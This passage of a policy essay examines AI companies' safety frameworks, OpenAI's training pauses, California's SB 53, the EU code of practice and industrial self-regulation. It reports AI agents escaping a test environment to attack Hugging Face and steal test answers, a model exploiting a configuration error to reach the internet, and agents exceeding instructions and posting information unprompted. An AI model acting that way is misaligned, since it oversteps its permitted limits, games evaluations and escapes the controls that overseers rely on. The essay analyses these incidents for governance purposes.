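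The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists non-binding goals, such as finding unconventional ways to secure Anthropic's systems, and the company grades its own progress towards them. By April it had met two, though one was to launch some research projects and the other to complete an internal report. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. They also cover some models that only employees use, which matters because a model can do harm before its release.

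Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. It still contains promises to delay a model, but they depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
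| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their protections | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Any other situation | To "strongly consider" a pause if it would make its models safer | Anthropic decides at the time |

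The last row includes the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The original promise would have been most useful in that case, but the exception in the second version had already weakened it.

The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has set a high bar for those. Either the model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI must double the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. For example, if models normally became 9 times better in a year by some measure, they would have to become 81 times better.

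In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures whether overall progress is speeding up. If AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the total unchanged, the model would not meet the test. The company wants to detect when AI begins to accelerate its own development, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a model that offsets a slowdown elsewhere might already be very capable.

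Anthropic's chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy decide whether each Risk Report is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps to choose the board. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

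About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Employees can report breaches anonymously. The July version of its framework reduced the number of people guaranteed to see a complete Risk Report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. Anthropic explained that the reports might contain very sensitive information and that the company was growing. Those reasons are sensible, but the change leaves fewer people able to spot a misleading public version.

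### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz thinks so. In his view, people relied on the promise, some when deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and Anthropic benefited from their trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 traders put the chance at about zero.

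Habryka nevertheless believes Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it. On this view, a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, was less forgiving and wrote that he had never believed in the policy.

Some defenders argued that circumstances had changed. David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known online as davidad, wrote that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like.

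Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

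They also object that a company will probably get much less attention for releasing a dangerous model while reporting that the risk is high than it would from the scandal of breaking a promise not to release it. They add that other developers, who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken them without publishing anything in return. They also argue that if the problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

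It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise before the time came to keep it, as Google did with its list of forbidden uses. Nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model in breach of the pause clause. The written policy also allowed for amendments, although employees' assurances led people to expect a firmer commitment. It is less clear how the new policy fits with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to carry on in a close race, while the Seoul commitments contain no exception for cases where competitors carry on.

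### When a promise to pause can hold

A simple example makes Anthropic's argument about competitors easier to assess. Suppose companies A and B each have an AI model that has crossed a dangerous threshold, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can pause or continue. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

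| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A has promised to pause whatever happens. B gets 3 if it pauses too and 4 if it continues, so it continues. A then gets 0, but could get 1 by breaking its promise. In this prisoner's dilemma, unless something else holds A to its promise, both companies continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

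Suppose A promises to pause only as long as B does. If B continues, A will too, and B will get 1 instead of 4, so B does better by pausing and getting 3. A also has to believe that B would continue if A did, or A will be tempted to continue while B pauses. The promise holds if both companies make it and each can see what the other is doing.

Seeing what the other company is doing is difficult, because training happens inside private data centres. Let q be the chance that A discovers in time that B is secretly continuing. B can then expect

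q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

from cheating, compared with 3 from pausing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when q is more than one third. If the prize for getting ahead were 10 instead of 4, q would have to be more than seven ninths, or about 78%. The more valuable advanced AI becomes, the better companies need to be able to check on one another.

Anthropic's promise to match others' protections applies only if it has strong evidence about every company with a highly capable model, so each additional competitor makes that condition harder to meet. If there were five such companies and each had an independent 90% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59%. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to be sure which situation it is in.

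Pausing alone can still make sense for a company if the payoffs are different. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting, which is why Anthropic can promise to delay in the first row of its table. If continuing is likely to cause a damaging accident, a company might get 2 instead of 4 from continuing while its competitor waits, and would then prefer to pause too. If continuing became dangerous enough, it would pause even when its competitor did not. OpenAI may have been in that position in 2026.

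### OpenAI's pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards are sufficient. A model that reaches Critical needs sufficient safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

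The rule for Critical models came into use in August 2026. A forthcoming OpenAI model, Astra, performed well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model given only a broad goal could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and slowed its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is hard to judge.

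OpenAI was already under pressure from an accident in July, when its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack showed that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. It had also put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers.

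Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but outsiders could not easily compare the two companies' unreleased models. A company that has not paused may be safer than its competitor, or it may have looked less carefully for problems.

OpenAI stopped again the following month, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. These details come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

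The public learned of this pause several days after it began, and at first in connection with separate problems from the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those problems. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and one had posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

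On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an AI agent, so OpenAI was giving up something valuable by holding the model back.

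These are among the clearest cases of a frontier developer making a real sacrifice for safety. The two training pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total. Zuckerberg had warned that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead, yet OpenAI still released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI rated that model Critical for cybersecurity, but its framework allowed the release once the company itself judged the safeguards sufficient.

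The framework explains only part of this restraint. OpenAI followed the framework's rules closely when it slowed the first Astra model, but the September pause followed a security failure, and the company could hardly have kept training models that had just got onto the internet. Lawmakers and experts were also demanding a slower pace, although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A promise made in advance may have helped, but the incidents had also made it much more dangerous for the company to carry on.

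OpenAI has since tried to make its rules stricter. By August it was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

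OpenAI also wants competitors to accept similar limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay of 30 November by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and propose that developers agree on capability thresholds, which a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This is meant to stop cautious companies from being left behind, which is the problem in the payoff table. But the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a way to check compliance, q stays low and the conditional promise is no more reliable than a unilateral one.

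### Three dismissals

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is following its framework. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

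The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

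Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to protect sensitive information, especially about weaknesses in its security, and a researcher can break a rule while trying to help an outside evaluator. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the rules. Other employees may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if OpenAI did not intend this.

The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot in which METR and other outside groups review the company's safeguards and internal monitoring. The pilot includes procedures for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. Clear rules of this kind would let researchers know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, and would make it harder for the company to punish them for saying it.

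## Safety frameworks written into law in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires these developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what they commit to in it. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised, and they can follow a detailed, voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting those duties.

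### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders must estimate which models qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, cites estimates that only three models, made by OpenAI and xAI, exceed the threshold. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders can't make good estimates for developers that disclose nothing.

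A large developer's framework must explain, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act itself sets no thresholds for a model's capabilities and specifies no safeguards. It requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can rewrite that framework, even to withdraw a promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

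SB 53 also sets a deadline for reporting safety tests, which the White House commitments lacked. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Releasing a model without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now probably break the law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example, where skipping safety tests saves a developer $40 million and outsiders notice one time in ten, a single fine would add at most $100,000 to the expected penalty. A lawsuit might hurt the developer more than the fine, because it would bring bad publicity and the state could demand internal documents.

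The Act forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who works on making models more capable would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The Act protects reports only to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which featured in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

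### What lawmakers left out

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have banned the release of some models, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

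California nearly brought back mandatory audits in 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require an annual independent audit of whether each company was following its own framework. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state must now depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's view that the bill he signed "does a little, not enough".

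New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The first version required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did neither. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in 2026. The table, based on CSIS's comparison, shows how the older laws differ.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
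|---|---|---|---|
| Models subject to the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the regulator |
| Harms covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same | Also harm to infrastructure, rights and the environment |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
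| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Required by the code, with exceptions |

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it gives few details. To supply the details, thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

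A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways would bring. Machine manufacturers follow harmonised standards for much the same reason.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the rules would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright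 requirements, but has to find its own way to prove it does.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does go beyond the Act in requiring outside evaluation of the most advanced models, although a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, who led some of the drafting, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". Meta must still comply with the Act, so by refusing to sign it has mainly given up a convenient way of showing compliance.

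The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum for Google's parent would be about $10.5 billion. California would have to prove more than 10,000 violations to collect as much. No EU fine under these powers had been publicly reported by early December.

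### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

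OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. OpenAI's tests and internal advisory group had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

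The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and it had announced no action by early December. The dispute is about whether unclear wording in a framework should count against the company that wrote it. SB 53 excuses a false statement about a framework if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it does not excuse failing to follow the framework. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have been honest and still have broken the law. A court might instead accept any reasonable interpretation by the company that wrote the framework, in which case vague wording would protect companies from the attorney general as it has protected them from critics.

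### A hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. In August, an official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident.

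Three of the Act's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. It is debatable whether this definition covered the attack. OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment, so the exception for tests may not apply. But it is unclear whether getting out involved deceiving OpenAI, or how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU code's rule that companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days fits the attack better, though it is less clear how that rule applies to an unreleased model.

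Other states acted without a frontier AI law. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and asked it to stop such tests until it could show it could control them.

Later that month, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In November *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, still listed better reporting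 of serious incidents among the improvements California needed.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. Although he had written the strictest of these bills, Wiener was for the moment also asking for another voluntary commitment. According to his press release, he joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking developers to agree among themselves on a pace for AI development.

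### Companies for and against

OpenAI had changed its position considerably. It opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. It argued that the Space Race would have been harder to win if state regulations had held back work on transistors.

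The state and EU rules have turned out to be fairly similar. New York replaced its definition of a covered model with California's, and CSIS found the same core requirements in most of the state laws and bills and in the EU's rules. Deadlines and audits still differ, but a company that meets the strictest version of each requirement will usually satisfy the other versions. OpenAI later supported the New York and Illinois laws and now hopes that matching state laws will become a national standard.

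Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It had already proposed its own transparency law, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. A company that already publishes a framework gives up little when the law requires its competitors to publish one too, and it no longer has to worry about free riders. This is a good reason for a careful company to support such a law, but it also helps explain why the laws that passed resemble what leading companies were already doing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

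Some supporters of light regulation think the law is better for being narrow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiment, but adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out. These arguments are reasonable against writing specific safeguards into law but weaker against audits, because an auditor could check whether a company had followed its framework without dictating what the framework contained.

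President Trump's administration has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on them but dropped it. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace the state laws. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a bipartisan draft of a federal bill followed in June. SB 53 was still in force in November, but under its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal law could cancel duties that companies already have.

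Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that some of the companies now calling for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

### Frameworks before and after the laws

Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework standard practice, and complained only that their reporting was inconsistent. The law therefore did little to bring these frameworks into existence. It may matter more for the next developer that grows large enough to qualify, which will have to publish one.

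Some evidence suggests that companies became more careful about what they promised. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is suspicious, because such a promise becomes a legal liability once a state can enforce it. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary commitments in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

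That separation may matter more than the withdrawal, because any company could put what it is sure to do in the binding document and its more ambitious promises in another. No court has ruled on whether this works, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI also clarified its framework in a way that favoured fewer safeguards, although it maintains that the framework had always meant this.

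Neither case shows that the law caused a company to promise less. But California can punish a developer for breaking a promise and not for declining to make one, which gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer vague wording. This incentive is weaker in the EU because its code sets out much of what a company must do. A minimum standard for frameworks would also weaken it in California, but could write the wrong tests into law.

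California has imposed no known penalty in eleven months, which could mean that companies are complying or that their frameworks are worded too loosely to violate. The public can't find out how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Even a report of no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the attack on Hugging Face would not have appeared in it.

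## Self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and securities industries

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, and researchers can seldom compare companies that made them with similar ones that did not. Older industries provide better evidence. American stockbrokers have had a self-regulatory organisation since 1939 and nuclear power companies since 1979, and chemical manufacturers have had a shared safety programme since 1989. Jennifer Nash, who studies environmental codes, observes that trade associations impose these codes in industries the public thinks are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

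### A programme without an iron fist

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, according to the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied self-regulation in several industries. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

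The American chemical companies needed to repair their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation on its own.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures rather than results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

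### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because federal law had required manufacturers to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

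A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. They used the quantity that a company must report if it spills, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

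where expected emissions are those typical of a plant with the same number of employees in the same branch of the industry. A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers.

Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had dirtier plants or had well-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised. Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, which over six years would add up to about a third of the standard deviation between companies.

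After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care increased their annual rate of pollution reduction by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members increased theirs by only about 2. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but Responsible Care does not seem to have made its members cut theirs any faster.

The evidence that the programme slowed its members down is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on companies that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made those emissions appear higher at the start.

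In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for which companies choose to join Responsible Care. If the ones that join are those that struggle to cut pollution, their slow progress is weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore needed predictors of joining that didn't directly affect the plant they were measuring, and one approach was to look at the company's other plants. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, for example, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme without any pressure in Louisiana. For companies with a single plant, they relied on other predictors, including membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

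Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with a similar plant whose owner had not joined. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

This estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. In an earlier draft, which used fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. They also reported that, before any adjustment, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s and other companies' by 2.6%. An industry spokesman could truthfully quote those figures, but members started from a higher level and so had more to cut. The safest reading is that Responsible Care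 produced no detectable reduction in pollution and may have increased it.

### How a safety scheme can attract polluters

A programme to reduce pollution can increase it. In an invented example, a polluting company faces lawsuits, protests and inspections that cost it $12 million a year, and it could end them by spending $10 million a year on cleaner equipment. Acting alone, it would clean up.

Suppose the company can instead join an industry scheme for $1 million a year, and membership convinces enough people of its good intentions to remove $8 million of the pressure. Its total cost is now $5 million ($1 million in dues and $4 million in remaining pressure), half the cost of cleaning up. A clean company gains less from joining because it faced little pressure to begin with. The scheme therefore appeals most to polluters and removes much of their reason to improve.

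Economists call the first effect adverse selection and the second moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both, along with free riding, as the main problems for such schemes. In the example, an association that measured emissions and expelled dirty members would solve all three, because the company could no longer get the $8 million benefit without cleaning up.

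Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the scheme existed. Members benefited from this protection whether or not their conduct justified it.

### Fewer accidents

Members may have earned some of that trust, because Responsible Care apparently did much better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants over the same period and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even that would save $180 million a year,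 around 5% of the industry's total accident costs, which they put at $3 billion to $5 billion a year in slides on the research.

The two estimates are far apart, but both favour the programme. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and becomes widely known, so the company has good reason to use any safety advice it picks up at an industry meeting. Ordinary pollution mostly harms other people, who may not know where it came from. If this explanation is right, a voluntary scheme can work well when members already want the result and mainly lack knowledge.

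### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the trade association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), answered the criticism by pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. King has since written for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. If so, outside researchers using public data helped bring about improvements that years of self-assessment had not.

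*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the certification process, which began in 2005. Every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007 and then renew its certificate every three years. Accredited firms inspected both headquarters and plants. They checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but not how much it emitted.

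*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the self-regulation programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents.

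Certification may have come too late to have much measurable effect. By 2002, laws already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so a voluntary scheme had less to add. The studies also had only about five years of data after the audits began. Still, the results give little support to the idea that an independent audit is enough. An auditor who checks only that a company has a procedure can certify a company whose procedure achieves nothing. The yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its safety policy has a similar limit.

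### Nuclear inspections by other companies' engineers

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. That December the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every American nuclear plant. The National Commission described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted the oil industry to have something similar.

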